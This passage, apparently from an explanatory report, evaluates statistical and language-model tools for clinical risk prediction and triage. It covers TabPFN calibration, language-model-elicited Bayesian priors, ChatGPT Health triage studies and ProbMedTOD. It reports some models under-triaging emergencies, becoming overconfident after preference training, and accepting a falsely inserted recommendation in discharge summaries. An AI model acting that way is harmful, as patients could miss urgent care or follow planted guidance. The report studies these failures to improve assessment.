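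A Dirichlet prior applies to one table row, and anyone can read its weight as a number of extra patients. The simulated prior applies to whole rules for predicting risk from findings, so patients with one or two findings help to estimate the risk for a patient with four, as they do in a regression. But a doctor cannot inspect the simulated prior or add the knowledge that a tumour never lowers the risk of coma. The prior also contains no medical knowledge, because the columns of the simulated tables don't represent real variables, and the same prior would be used for liver disease and loan defaults.

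### Comparisons on patients' records

The strongest claims for TabPFN come from its developers, whose affiliations include Prior Labs, the company that sells it. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2025) reports that TabPFN led the best rivals by 0.13 to 0.19 in normalised AUC. Normalising stretches the gap between the worst and best models on each data set, so the lead in ordinary AUC was smaller.

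Independent results are mixed. *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* (Shaktah, Gustav and colleagues, 2026) compared TabPFN v2.5 with 12 conventional methods on 12 tasks, using cohorts of 788 to 139,528 patients. TabPFN had a higher AUC than the best conventional method in two tasks and a lower one in ten, mostly by less than 0.02. The comparison slightly favours conventional methods, because the team picked the best of the 12 for each task after seeing the results. In the 21 earlier clinical comparisons that the paper lists, TabPFN did better in seven, conventional methods did better in seven, and the better method depended on the task in the other seven.

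Cohort size may explain part of this, since a prior matters most when data are scarce. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), TabPFN-3 scored higher than XGBoost on small diabetes and heart disease data sets (0.842 against 0.828, and 0.901 against 0.885). It scored lower on two large intensive-care databases (0.792 against 0.819, and 0.759 against 0.792). Both leads on the small data sets are within the reported margins of error, so they support this explanation only weakly.

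TabPFN sometimes outperforms logistic regression by only a small margin. *Utilizing prior-data-fitted networks and in-context learning*, a study of brain haemorrhage after stroke treatment, reports external AUCs of 0.955 for TabPFN, 0.949 for logistic regression and 0.931 for XGBoost, although XGBoost had the best Brier score (0.047, against 0.051 for TabPFN). TabPFN's lead over logistic regression was larger in *Prediction of cognitive impairment in Parkinson's disease using TabPFN* (0.822 against 0.728), but this result came from cross-validation in one small cohort.

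TabPFN's performance can also fall at a new hospital. In *Screening for Cough Variant Asthma Using the TabPFN Model*, the AUC fell from 0.964 in the internal test to 0.858 at another hospital. In *Prognostic prediction of pulmonary neuroendocrine carcinoma using a transformer-based artificial intelligence model*, calibration was acceptable for most models in the internal test but clearly worse in the external cohort.

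### Calibration when the true risks are known

Nobody knows a real patient's true risk, which makes calibration hard to measure in small studies. Ebrahim (2026) avoided this problem in *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* by simulating patients, and registered the analysis plan in advance. The study compared three tabular models, TabPFN-3.5 (released in September 2026), TabICLv2 and Mitra-v2, with a logistic regression that mildly penalizes extreme weights. Ebrahim declares no competing interests.

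One setting is close to the example cohort, with 500 patients, a 10% event rate and eight predictors. In the simplest version of this setting, TabPFN-3.5's calibration error averaged 1.5 percentage points, within one percentage point of the regression's. With 200 patients, the regression was overconfident, with median calibration slopes of 0.72 to 0.75. TabPFN-3.5's median slopes at 200 and 500 patients were between 1.02 and 1.19, so its predicted risks were slightly too close to the average.

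Larger cohorts did not guarantee good calibration for any model. The next table gives the share of simulated cohorts of 3,000 patients that produced an acceptable model. A model was acceptable if its calibration intercept was within 0.1 of 0, its slope was within 0.1 of 1, and its average predicted risk was within one percentage point of the truth at event rates of 10% and 30%, or within 0.3 points at 3%.

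| Event rate | Regression, TabPFN-3.5 and Mitra-v2 | TabICLv2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 35% to 50% | 1% to 3% |
| 10% | 63% to 78% | 8% to 13% |
| 30% | 75% to 83% | 29% to 39% |

TabICLv2's low shares of passing cohorts come largely from its default temperature of 0.9, which makes every prediction more extreme. With the temperature at 1, between 62% and 71% of cohorts passed at the 10% event rate. A hospital could easily overlook this setting.

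Ebrahim's conclusion that these models are no shortcut to calibration is fair for cohorts of thousands, but probably too harsh for small ones. The margin for calling two models equivalent was so wide that even the true risks counted as no better than the regression in 12 of 48 scenarios. Across 1,000 randomly drawn designs, each tabular model beat the regression by more than one percentage point in 25% to 38% of them and lost by that much in none. Most of the wins were in small cohorts with many predictors. However, a regression with slopes near 0.7 is not hard to beat, and stronger shrinkage might remove some of the tabular models' advantage.

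Neither Ebrahim nor Shaktah and colleagues included a Bayesian network, so their results don't show whether TabPFN would do better than one with an expert diagram and sensible priors. The specialist hospital has to choose between these two models.

### Probability tables from a language model

Language models, unlike TabPFN, have learned from text about medicine. *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization* (Nafar, Venable and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they could fill in the probability tables of 80 published Bayesian networks from medicine and other fields. For each row, a model received descriptions of the variables and a question such as how probable lung cancer is in a smoker. Most models came closer to the published tables than a uniform guess did. Asking about each value separately usually worked better than asking for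 the whole row. GPT-4o was the most accurate on medical networks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on networks with probabilities near 0 or 1 and worst on the others, a sign of overconfidence.

Nafar and colleagues then used the language model's answers as Dirichlet priors with a chosen weight. For the row with three patients, all of whom had the event, a prior weighted as ten patients with an elicited risk of 10% again gives an estimate of 31%. An elicited risk of 40% would give 54%, so in such a row the language model's answer affects the estimate as much as the patient data do.

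The elicited priors helped most with 3 to 30 simulated cases. Three cases with the prior gave more accurate tables than 30 cases without one. The prior still helped with 1,000 cases, because some rows remained nearly empty, but with 10,000 the raw frequencies were best. These gains are partly due to comparison with a weak baseline, a uniform prior. A prior centred on the overall event rate would have been a stronger one. The published tables are also only estimates, and since the networks are public, the language models may have seen them in training, as Nafar and colleagues acknowledge.

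A more practical test used the networks to classify new records from nine real data sets. With ten training records, the prior raised the average F1 score from 0.63 to 0.70 in networks whose arrows came from hill climbing. With all the training records, the score rose only from 0.71 to 0.72. The ten-record result is optimistic because the team had learned the arrows from the full training data, which a hospital with ten records would not have. The prior can also lower the score, as it did on a data set of congressional votes, from 0.87 to 0.80 with 20 records.

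The language models in these experiments were given the diagram, so the results do not show how well they can propose its arrows. Nafar and colleagues call preliminary work on eliciting arrows promising, and eliciting them could help with a cohort of 500. In the example with milder inflammation, a language model might suggest the arrow from symptom to test that the search missed, because inflammation can cause both findings. It might also suggest incorrect arrows, and each would spread the patients over more table rows, so clinicians should review its list. For healthcare, Nafar and colleagues recommend using elicited probabilities only as a starting point.

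### Patients outside the cohort

Suppose a table row contains three patients and the true risk at the specialist hospital is 10%. The raw frequency has a standard deviation of 17 percentage points. A prior worth ten patients and centred on 10% reduces this to 4 points. But if district patients with the same findings have a risk of 2%, the estimate is 8 points too high for them on average, with or without the prior.

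Ebrahim's exploratory tests on real patients show both effects. In the International Stroke Trial, the models learned from British patients and predicted outcomes in other countries. For death within 14 days, TabPFN-3.5's calibration error with 200 training patients was 2.4 percentage points lower than the regression's, and with 3,000 the two errors were almost equal. The prior reduced chance error, and the benefit held in other countries. The results differed greatly for two outcomes whose frequency changed.

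| | Death or dependency six months after a stroke | Death in hospital with sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Event rate, training patients | 80% | 4.9% |
| Event rate, test patients | 55% | 19% |
| Calibration intercept, all models | −1.1 to −1.5 | 1.2 to 1.5 |
| Average calibration error | 20 to 22 points | 12 to 14 points |
| The same after recalibration on 500 local patients | 1.4 to 2.3 points | 2.5 to 3.3 points |

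The two error rows cover the regression and the three tabular models. The change in event frequency alone would shift the intercept by about −1.2 and +1.5, so it explains most of the failure. Pretraining did not prevent this failure, but data from local patients corrected most of it. However, 500 local patients included about 275 events in the stroke data and 95 in the sepsis data. At a district hospital with a 3% event rate, 500 patients would include 15 events.

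Broad pretraining might still supply the missing information, since it covers far more situations than one hospital sees. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) describes adding simulated data sets to pretraining in which the cases to be predicted come from a different group than the training cases, as patients at a new hospital do. Earlier pretrained tabular models had trailed tuned conventional models on such problems. TabPFN-3.5 matched the best conventional models on data sets of up to 100,000 rows, but tuned neural networks stayed ahead when the benchmark included larger data sets. Prior Labs tested its own product and departed slightly from the benchmark's usual procedure. The new version also has a larger network, so the simulated data sets may not be the reason for the gain.

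A model can learn from simulated groups how much groups tend to differ, but not how a particular hospital differs. Suppose the disease frequency is 10% in half of the simulated new hospitals and 2% in the other half. For a patient with the symptom and a positive test, the best single prediction is (0.048 + 0.0096) / (0.066 + 0.0292), or 61%. This is right on average across hospitals, but the correct risk is 73% in the first half and 33% in the second.

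A language model has a better chance, because its training text describes many kinds of hospital. It might correctly estimate the disease frequency in district hospitals at 2%. If the analyst used this estimate as a prior worth ten patients and added the specialist hospital's 50 cases among 500 patients, the new estimate would be (0.2 + 50) / 510, or 9.8%. This calculation treats the specialist patients as if they came from the district, so they outweigh the correct prior.

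Nafar and colleagues suggest that elicited priors can help when data are biased, but their classification tests do not show this, because the training and test records came from the same data sets. An analyst who trusts the 2% should enter it directly in the disease's table for the district hospital, replacing the specialist hospital's 10%. The analyst would still have to check the 2% against confirmed diagnoses from the district, because the specialist hospital's records cannot confirm it.

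## Judging language models that advise from incomplete information

A patient who describes a symptom to a chatbot gets advice without anyone building a network or choosing a cohort. Language models may escape the limits of a model fitted to 500 patients, because their training text describes far more patients than one hospital sees, and they can ask for a missing finding or decline to answer. But outsiders rarely know which patients the text describes, and a language model can write a fluent answer to a question that lacks the facts needed to settle it.

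An assessor can test both claims in much the same way as for a network, starting with the model's confidence.

### Getting a probability out of a language model

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). If an analyst asks whether a patient has pneumonia and allows only "yes" or "no", the probability of "yes" can serve as the predicted risk. Longer answers are harder to interpret. If 40% of possible answers name "pneumonia", 20% "chest infection" and 10% "lung infection", the analyst has to decide whether these are one diagnosis with a probability of 70%. If the model writes reasoning that concludes the patient has pneumonia before it answers, it will assign "pneumonia" a probability near 100%, even if the reasoning was doubtful.

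The analyst can instead prompt the model for a percentage. This works with any chatbot, but the number is generated text like the rest of the answer, so the analyst needs to check it against outcomes.

A third method is to ask the same question many times and count how often each answer appears. If 14 of 20 answers name pneumonia, the estimate is 70%, with a 95% interval from 48% to 85%. More repetitions narrow the interval, but they only measure how consistent the model is. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, asked five models 25 times about a patient with an asthma attack. When Gemini 3.1 Pro had to choose one of four letters, it never chose emergency care. When it answered the same case in its own words, it recommended emergency care all 25 times. Repetition would have made the model look certain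 in both formats. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care 4 times out of 25 when choosing a letter and all 25 times in its own words, while two Claude models recommended it every time in either format.

Developers usually train a language model further on human preferences, and this can disturb its probabilities. Raters compare pairs of answers, and the training makes preferred answers more probable while keeping the model close to its earlier version. In the standard form of this training, the best solution for two possible answers is

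new odds = old odds × exp(difference in reward / β)

where β sets how strongly the training holds the model to its earlier version. Suppose the model gave pneumonia a probability of 70%, and 70% of such patients have it. A rater who considers pneumonia the best answer will prefer it every time, not 70% of the time. With a reward difference of 1 and a β of 0.5, the odds rise by a factor of 7.4 and the probability becomes 95%. Raters may also prefer answers that sound sure. Temperature scaling can undo some of the damage.

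### Revising a judgement on new information

In a script concordance test, the test-taker reads a short case and a possible diagnosis, then rates how much one new finding changes the diagnosis's likelihood. Answers usually run from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely), and the marks depend on how many experts chose each answer. In the three-node network, a negative test lowers a patient's risk from 25% to 7%. If six of ten experts rate this change −1, three rate it −2 and one rates it 0, an answer of −1 earns a full mark, −2 earns half a mark and 0 earns a sixth of a mark.

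McCoy and colleagues published a test of this kind for language models in 2025. The test has 750 questions from ten international data sets, according to PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* The models often did worse than senior residents, which AusDoc's *AI can't beat doctors at this clinical reasoning test* attributes to overconfidence. *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, an earlier version of the study, found that o1-preview scored below GPT-4o, although o1-preview was trained to reason at length and did better on other medical tests. In ICT&health's *Study: AI falls short in clinical reasoning despite exam success*, McCoy says that advanced models gave too much weight to trivial details and failed to change their conclusions when they should have. The article also reports that some training meant to make models more helpful increased their overconfidence.

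GPT-4o and o1-preview date from 2024, so these scores are out of date. The test measures agreement with experts rather than accuracy. If the experts in the example gave the negative test result too little weight, a model that correctly answered −2 would lose half a mark.

*HealthContradict* avoids this problem by using questions with known answers, but its detailed results cover only two small open models. Llama 3.1 8B kept a wrong answer in 66.5% of cases even when given a correct document. When it had started with the right answer, a misleading document changed its answer in 58.7% of cases. Meditron3-8B, a version with extra medical training, had lower rates of both errors, at 38.3% and 31.9%. Making all of a model's answers more cautious cannot correct it if it updates too little in some cases and too much in others.

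Older models already did well at finding a diagnosis in a detailed case. The medical reference service epocrates summarises a 2026 *Science* study in which OpenAI's o1 included the correct diagnosis in its list for 78.3% of 143 published hospital cases and put it first for 52%. The model also outperformed physicians on real emergency department cases. Finding the right diagnosis is a different skill from revising a probability by the right amount, much as discrimination differs from calibration in a network.

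### Taking facts away

Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* describes a test of 21 publicly available models. They were increasingly accurate when given comprehensive information, but did poorly at listing the possible diagnoses when information was lacking. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (2026) reports the same pattern on 29 cases, probably from the same study. When a model narrows to one diagnosis too early, its output is less likely to include questions about the others.

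Small changes to a familiar question can make language models less accurate. Stanford Medicine (2026) describes an experiment by Bedi and colleagues, who replaced the correct option in multiple-choice questions with "none of the other answers". Accuracy fell by more than a third in some models, though the medical reasoning required was the same. In a 2025 study by Johri and colleagues, models also performed worse when they had to ask follow-up questions or work with incomplete information.

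The best-known test of a current consumer product is *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), by Ramaswamy and colleagues. ChatGPT Health is OpenAI's health assistant for the public, launched in January 2026. Over three days that month, the team entered 60 written cases, each in 16 versions, and received 960 answers. Each case was presented both with and without objective data (laboratory values, vital signs and examination findings). Three physicians had set the correct advice. The table shows the assistant's accuracy on the cases with a single correct answer.

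| Correct advice | With objective data | Without objective data |
|---|---|---|
| monitor at home | 65.6% | 4.7% |
| see a doctor in the next few weeks | 96.9% | 89.1% |
| see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours | 86.2% | 67.5% |
| go to the emergency department now | 43.8% | 53.1% |

Without objective data, the assistant sent 61 of 64 non-urgent patients to a doctor. These referrals were not necessarily errors, because the physicians' label stayed the same when the data were removed. The three-node network would fail such a test too. At a 10% threshold, it rightly recommends surgery for a patient with the symptom and no test result, but not after a negative test. If an examiner deleted the negative result but kept "do not operate" as the right answer, the network's recommendation to operate would be marked wrong.

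This does not explain all of the errors. For a patient who had suicidal thoughts and had identified a method, the assistant displayed its crisis message in all 16 conversations without laboratory values and vital signs, and in none of the 16 with them. Those values should not decide whether such a patient needs crisis help. For another suicidal patient, the message appeared in 7 of 16 conversations without the values and in all 16 with them, so adding them did not always suppress the message.

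A model may also accept false information in a patient's record. Becker's Hospital Review reports a February 2026 study in which researchers inserted one false recommendation into real hospital discharge summaries. Several of the nine models they tested accepted it as medical guidance. A doctor who pastes a record into a chatbot therefore cannot count on it to find the record's errors.

### Emergencies, and how the answer is scored

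The most widely reported result from the ChatGPT Health study was that the assistant under-triaged 52% of emergencies. That figure comes from 64 answers about two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a separate set of 128 answers about stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, the assistant recommended emergency care every time. Across all six conditions, the rate would be 17%.

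Ramaswamy and colleagues also told the assistant to give its final recommendation as a single letter, even if it would normally ask a question. Fraile Navarro and colleagues repeated the 60 cases, without the 16 variations, on six models: GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They varied the wording of the message and the form of the answer.

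| Message | Answer | Accuracy, all 60 cases | Emergencies under-triaged, 4 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | letter, with an explanation | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| original | free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| rewritten as a patient might put it | free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| rewritten as a patient might put it | letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored the free-text answers, although both were among the six models tested. According to their scoring, every answer counted as under-triage had recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. But the answers to the symptoms-only ketoacidosis case actually told the patient to check glucose and ketones at once, get seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or unavailable.

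A conditional answer is a policy, and scoring it as a single letter discards most of its content. By a keyword count, 60% of all free-text answers made urgent care depend on something the patient had yet to check or report, and 37% asked a direct question. If the advice depends on a glucose reading, its safety depends on whether the patient has a meter and acts on the result.

Format does not explain everything. In the asthma case with objective data, the patient's peak flow was 62% of their personal best and their carbon dioxide was raised. With the original prompt, the six models chose emergency care in 12 of 12 answers, while ChatGPT Health did so in 3 of 16. This suggests a real weakness in ChatGPT Health, which apparently ran on GPT-5 mini, a smaller model. The other asthma case is less clear. The six models did not reliably choose emergency care in any format, but the physician who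 reviewed a sample of the answers did not agree that it was the only defensible choice.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues have also moderated their claims. In an earlier version of their paper, they argued that natural conversation fixes triage errors, but the new results do not support this. They did not test ChatGPT Health, and although the reviewing physician judged 20 of 23 sampled answers safe, that sample is too small to call any model safe. Their study does show that a single percentage is a poor measure of triage unless it is reported with the prompt and the scoring rule.

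### A network that guides the questions

In sequential diagnosis, a model starts with the patient's main complaint and has to request the remaining findings. ProbMedTOD, the system built by Saley and colleagues, gives a language model a Bayesian network to help with this. It repeats four steps:

1. The patient answers a question, and the language model records each relevant symptom or risk factor as confirmed, denied or not mentioned.
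2. The network calculates a probability for every disease.
3. The language model reads these probabilities and the conversation, then chooses the next question or ends the interview.
4. At the end, it ranks the five most likely diagnoses.

The network assumes that the patient has exactly one disease. Each disease gets a score, and the scores are rescaled to add up to 1:

score = P(disease | risk factors) × ∏ P(confirmed symptom | disease) × ∏ (1 − P(denied symptom | disease))

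Gemini 3.8 Flash estimated these probabilities rather than calculating them from patient counts. It also extracted the symptoms and risk factors from a small set of notes and drew the arrows that a medical reference page supported. For 49 diseases, it used 144 notes and produced 839 arrows at a cost of about $16.

Saley and colleagues tested the system on 882 synthetic patients and on 197 hospital patients with lung disease. A language model played each patient, using that patient's notes. The table shows how often the system ranked the correct diagnosis first.

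| Model | Synthetic patients, alone | With the network | Lung patients, alone | With the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Nano 4B | 21% | 23% | 17% | 22% |
| Qwen3 4B | 37% | 47% | 36% | 45% |
| Qwen3 8B | 37% | 48% | 38% | 49% |
| Qwen3 32B | 52% | 53% | 46% | 48% |
| Qwen3.6 122B | 66% | 66% | 58% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 70% | 67% | 63% | 64% |

The network helped the two smaller Qwen models considerably but barely helped the large models. It lowered Gemini's accuracy from 79% to 75% on 599 patients with abdominal disease. Hospitals that must run a small model on their own computers, for privacy or cost, stand to benefit most from the network.

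Most of the benefit for Qwen3 8B on the synthetic patients came from showing the model the network's probabilities at the end. Using the network only to guide the questions raised accuracy from 37% to 38%, and showing the probabilities raised it to 48%. Better questions mattered more for the same model on lung patients, where they accounted for 5 of the 11 points gained. Choosing the question with the largest expected reduction in uncertainty usually did worse than letting the language model choose, probably because that rule accounts only for the effect of the next question.

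A wrong network lowers large models' scores. Saley and colleagues measured this with the mean reciprocal rank, which gives 1 point for a correct diagnosis in first place, ½ for second and so on. On synthetic patients, Gemini's score rose by 0.05 when the network's final list included the true disease and fell by 0.23 when it did not. The list included the true disease in 78% of cases, but Gemini would need about 82% to break even. Qwen3 4B gained 0.21 and lost 0.17, so it would need only 45%.

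The network's probabilities were also badly calibrated. The Brier score for its top diagnosis was 0.39 on synthetic patients and 0.44 on lung patients. Temperature scaling lowered these to 0.22 and 0.18, but that is only slightly better than giving every patient's top diagnosis the same probability. Without a language model, the network ranked the correct diagnosis first for 38% of synthetic patients and 27% of lung patients, and using those percentages as the constant probabilities would score about 0.24 and 0.20. Even after scaling, the network's probabilities are therefore little help in deciding which top diagnoses to trust.

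In one of the paper's examples, after a patient mentioned a bloody cough and denied smoking, the network put bronchiectasis (permanently widened airways) at 66% and the next disease at 21%, a ratio of about 3 to 1. The fitted temperature for lung patients shrinks that ratio to about 1.2 to 1, so the 66% was not useful. The ranking was still useful, because bronchiectasis was the correct diagnosis and a small model without the network had pursued a blood clot in the lung instead.

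To find the weakest part of the network, Saley and colleagues replaced its components with ones derived from a million synthetic cases. For Qwen3 4B, replacing the arrows raised accuracy from 47% to 59%, and then replacing the probabilities raised it to 62%. Replacing the lists of symptoms and risk factors did not improve on the automatic network. Although replacing Gemini's probability estimates added little accuracy, those estimates were only slightly closer to the data-based ones than random draws from a fitted normal distribution were (average divergence of 0.38 versus 0.41).

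The simulated patients make the task easier than it would be in a clinic. When the notes did not mention a finding, the standard simulator answered that the patient did not have it, so missing information was treated as evidence. In a harder version, where patients sometimes guessed or were unsure, Gemini without the network fell from 70% to 62% on the synthetic cases, and the network's benefit for Qwen3 4B shrank from 10 points to 1. Gemini also helped select the lung cases by removing those whose recorded code did not match the discharge diagnosis, so the sample probably contains too few ambiguous patients.

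### Advice that does not fit the patient or the place

A correct diagnosis can still lead to bad advice. *One Patient, Many Contexts* (Li, Reis and colleagues, 2025) calls an output a contextual error if it looks appropriate given the medical record but misses something important about the patient or the setting. The article's cases are illustrations rather than experiments. *Nature Medicine* published it in 2026 as *Scaling medical AI across clinical contexts*.

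In one example, a patient with a rare disease has both neurological and lung symptoms. A neurologist and a lung specialist each consider only the diseases of their own field, so neither finds the single disorder causing both sets of symptoms. A language model trained on material divided by specialty could make the same mistake.

A risk score used in several countries gives misleading results if it does not account for how common the disease is in each. The article also discusses preventive isoniazid, which the World Health Organization recommends for people with HIV where tuberculosis is common. A model that gave the same advice everywhere would fail to account for local tuberculosis rates, on which the recommendation depends.

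The third patient goes to an emergency department with severe symptoms after failing to see a cancer specialist. Reminding them to make an appointment won't help if they live far away and have no transport or childcare. Suppose seeing the specialist would help 30% of such patients but only 20% can attend, while monitoring at home would help 10% and 90% could manage it. Out of 100 patients, referral would then help 6 and monitoring 9. An influence diagram could include a node for whether the patient can attend, but a chatbot can account for the obstacle only if someone mentions it.

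Li and colleagues want models to adjust to a new specialty, population or task during use, without retraining. A language model might do this when a doctor states that the patient is at a district hospital. But the method does not supply the disease frequency there if it is missing from both the message and the training text. The article does not measure how well such adjustment works.

The ChatGPT Health study gives a limited test of social circumstances. Its 16 versions varied the patient's stated race and gender and whether there was a barrier to getting care. In urgent cases with one correct answer, under-triage was 17.0% when the patient was described as Black and 14.3% otherwise. The odds ratio was 1.96, but its 95% interval of 0.51 to 7.53 allows for no effect or a very large one. The figures for stated gender were the same, and a barrier to care made no clear difference. A remark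 intended to anchor the assistant's judgement had a much clearer effect, raising the share of shifted recommendations from 3.3% to 13.3% in cases where two levels of urgency were acceptable.

Changing a word in a message does not test how a model performs in another population, where symptoms, language and available care may all differ. A reviewer in the study's published peer review file suggested that the pattern of errors reflects the distribution of the training data. That is plausible, since the assistant handled textbook emergencies well and developing ones badly, but the study could not check it. An assessor can find out which ten hospitals supplied the patients for ENDORISK, but has no such list for most commercial language models and can learn about a population missing from their training data only by testing the model on it.

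### Broad training and abstention

Broad training brings large benefits. A 2026 comparison in *Nature Medicine*, described in CED Clinic's *General Purpose AI Models Beat Clinical AI Tools in Medical Study*, tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 against two products made for clinicians, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports that Gemini scored 97.4% on 500 licensing-exam questions, against 89.6% for OpenEvidence and 88.4% for UpToDate. It also reports that GPT scored highest on 500 items from HealthBench, a set of health conversations created by OpenAI, with 88.0%, while the clinical products scored just over 60%. The general models also did better on 100 real questions from clinicians, where 12 doctors judged the answers without knowing which system had written them.

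These results make it hard to argue that a narrow medical product is safer simply because it is specialised. But exam questions contain the facts needed to answer them, so a high score doesn't show whether a model would detect a missing fact.

Abstention depends on a model being right more often when it is confident. Suppose a model answers each of 100 cases ten times. All ten answers agree in 80 cases, and 76 of those are right. In the other 20, the most common answer is right in 8. If the model answers only when all ten answers agree, its accuracy rises from 84% to 95%, and doctors handle the remaining 20 cases. The model still gives four confident wrong answers, and asking it another hundred times might not expose them. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), a paper on when medical language models should abstain, takes its title from this kind of error. For example, all 25 of Gemini 3.1 Pro's letters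 in the asthma case wrongly ruled out emergency care.

A hospital can use local cases with confirmed outcomes to set the rule for when a model should abstain, as in conformal prediction, but a district hospital with 15 events has too few. The ability to ask follow-up questions is easier to defend, because the answer can supply a missing fact that the model would otherwise have to estimate. The free-text triage answers show that current models readily ask such questions, though the interviews with unsure patients show that the value of asking depends heavily on the reply.

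### Whether people act on the advice and benefit

Having doctors score a model's answers, or checking them against a recorded diagnosis, does not show that the answers improved anyone's health. A member of the public also has to describe the problem, understand the reply and follow it, and any of these steps can go wrong.

Suppose a chatbot gives the right advice to 95% of users who mention the decisive symptom and 50% of those who do not. If 70% of users mention it, about 82% get the right advice. If 80% of those follow it, only about 65% of all users receive the right advice and act on it, even though the chatbot would score 95% on a test with complete written cases. If the chatbot's questions led two-thirds of the users who had left out the symptom to mention it, the 65% would rise to about 72%. Without such questions, improving the model's accuracy only on fully described cases would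 add at most 3 points.

Even 72% might be no better than people would do without a chatbot. Testing this requires a trial that randomly assigns people to the chatbot or their usual sources of advice, lets them describe the problem in their own words, and records what they do next. A trial with invented cases can measure how many people choose the right level of care. Showing that the advice prevents deaths or complications requires real patients, probably thousands of them, as with other decision support. The developer may also replace the model before such a trial ends, in which case the result would apply to a version that patients no longer use.
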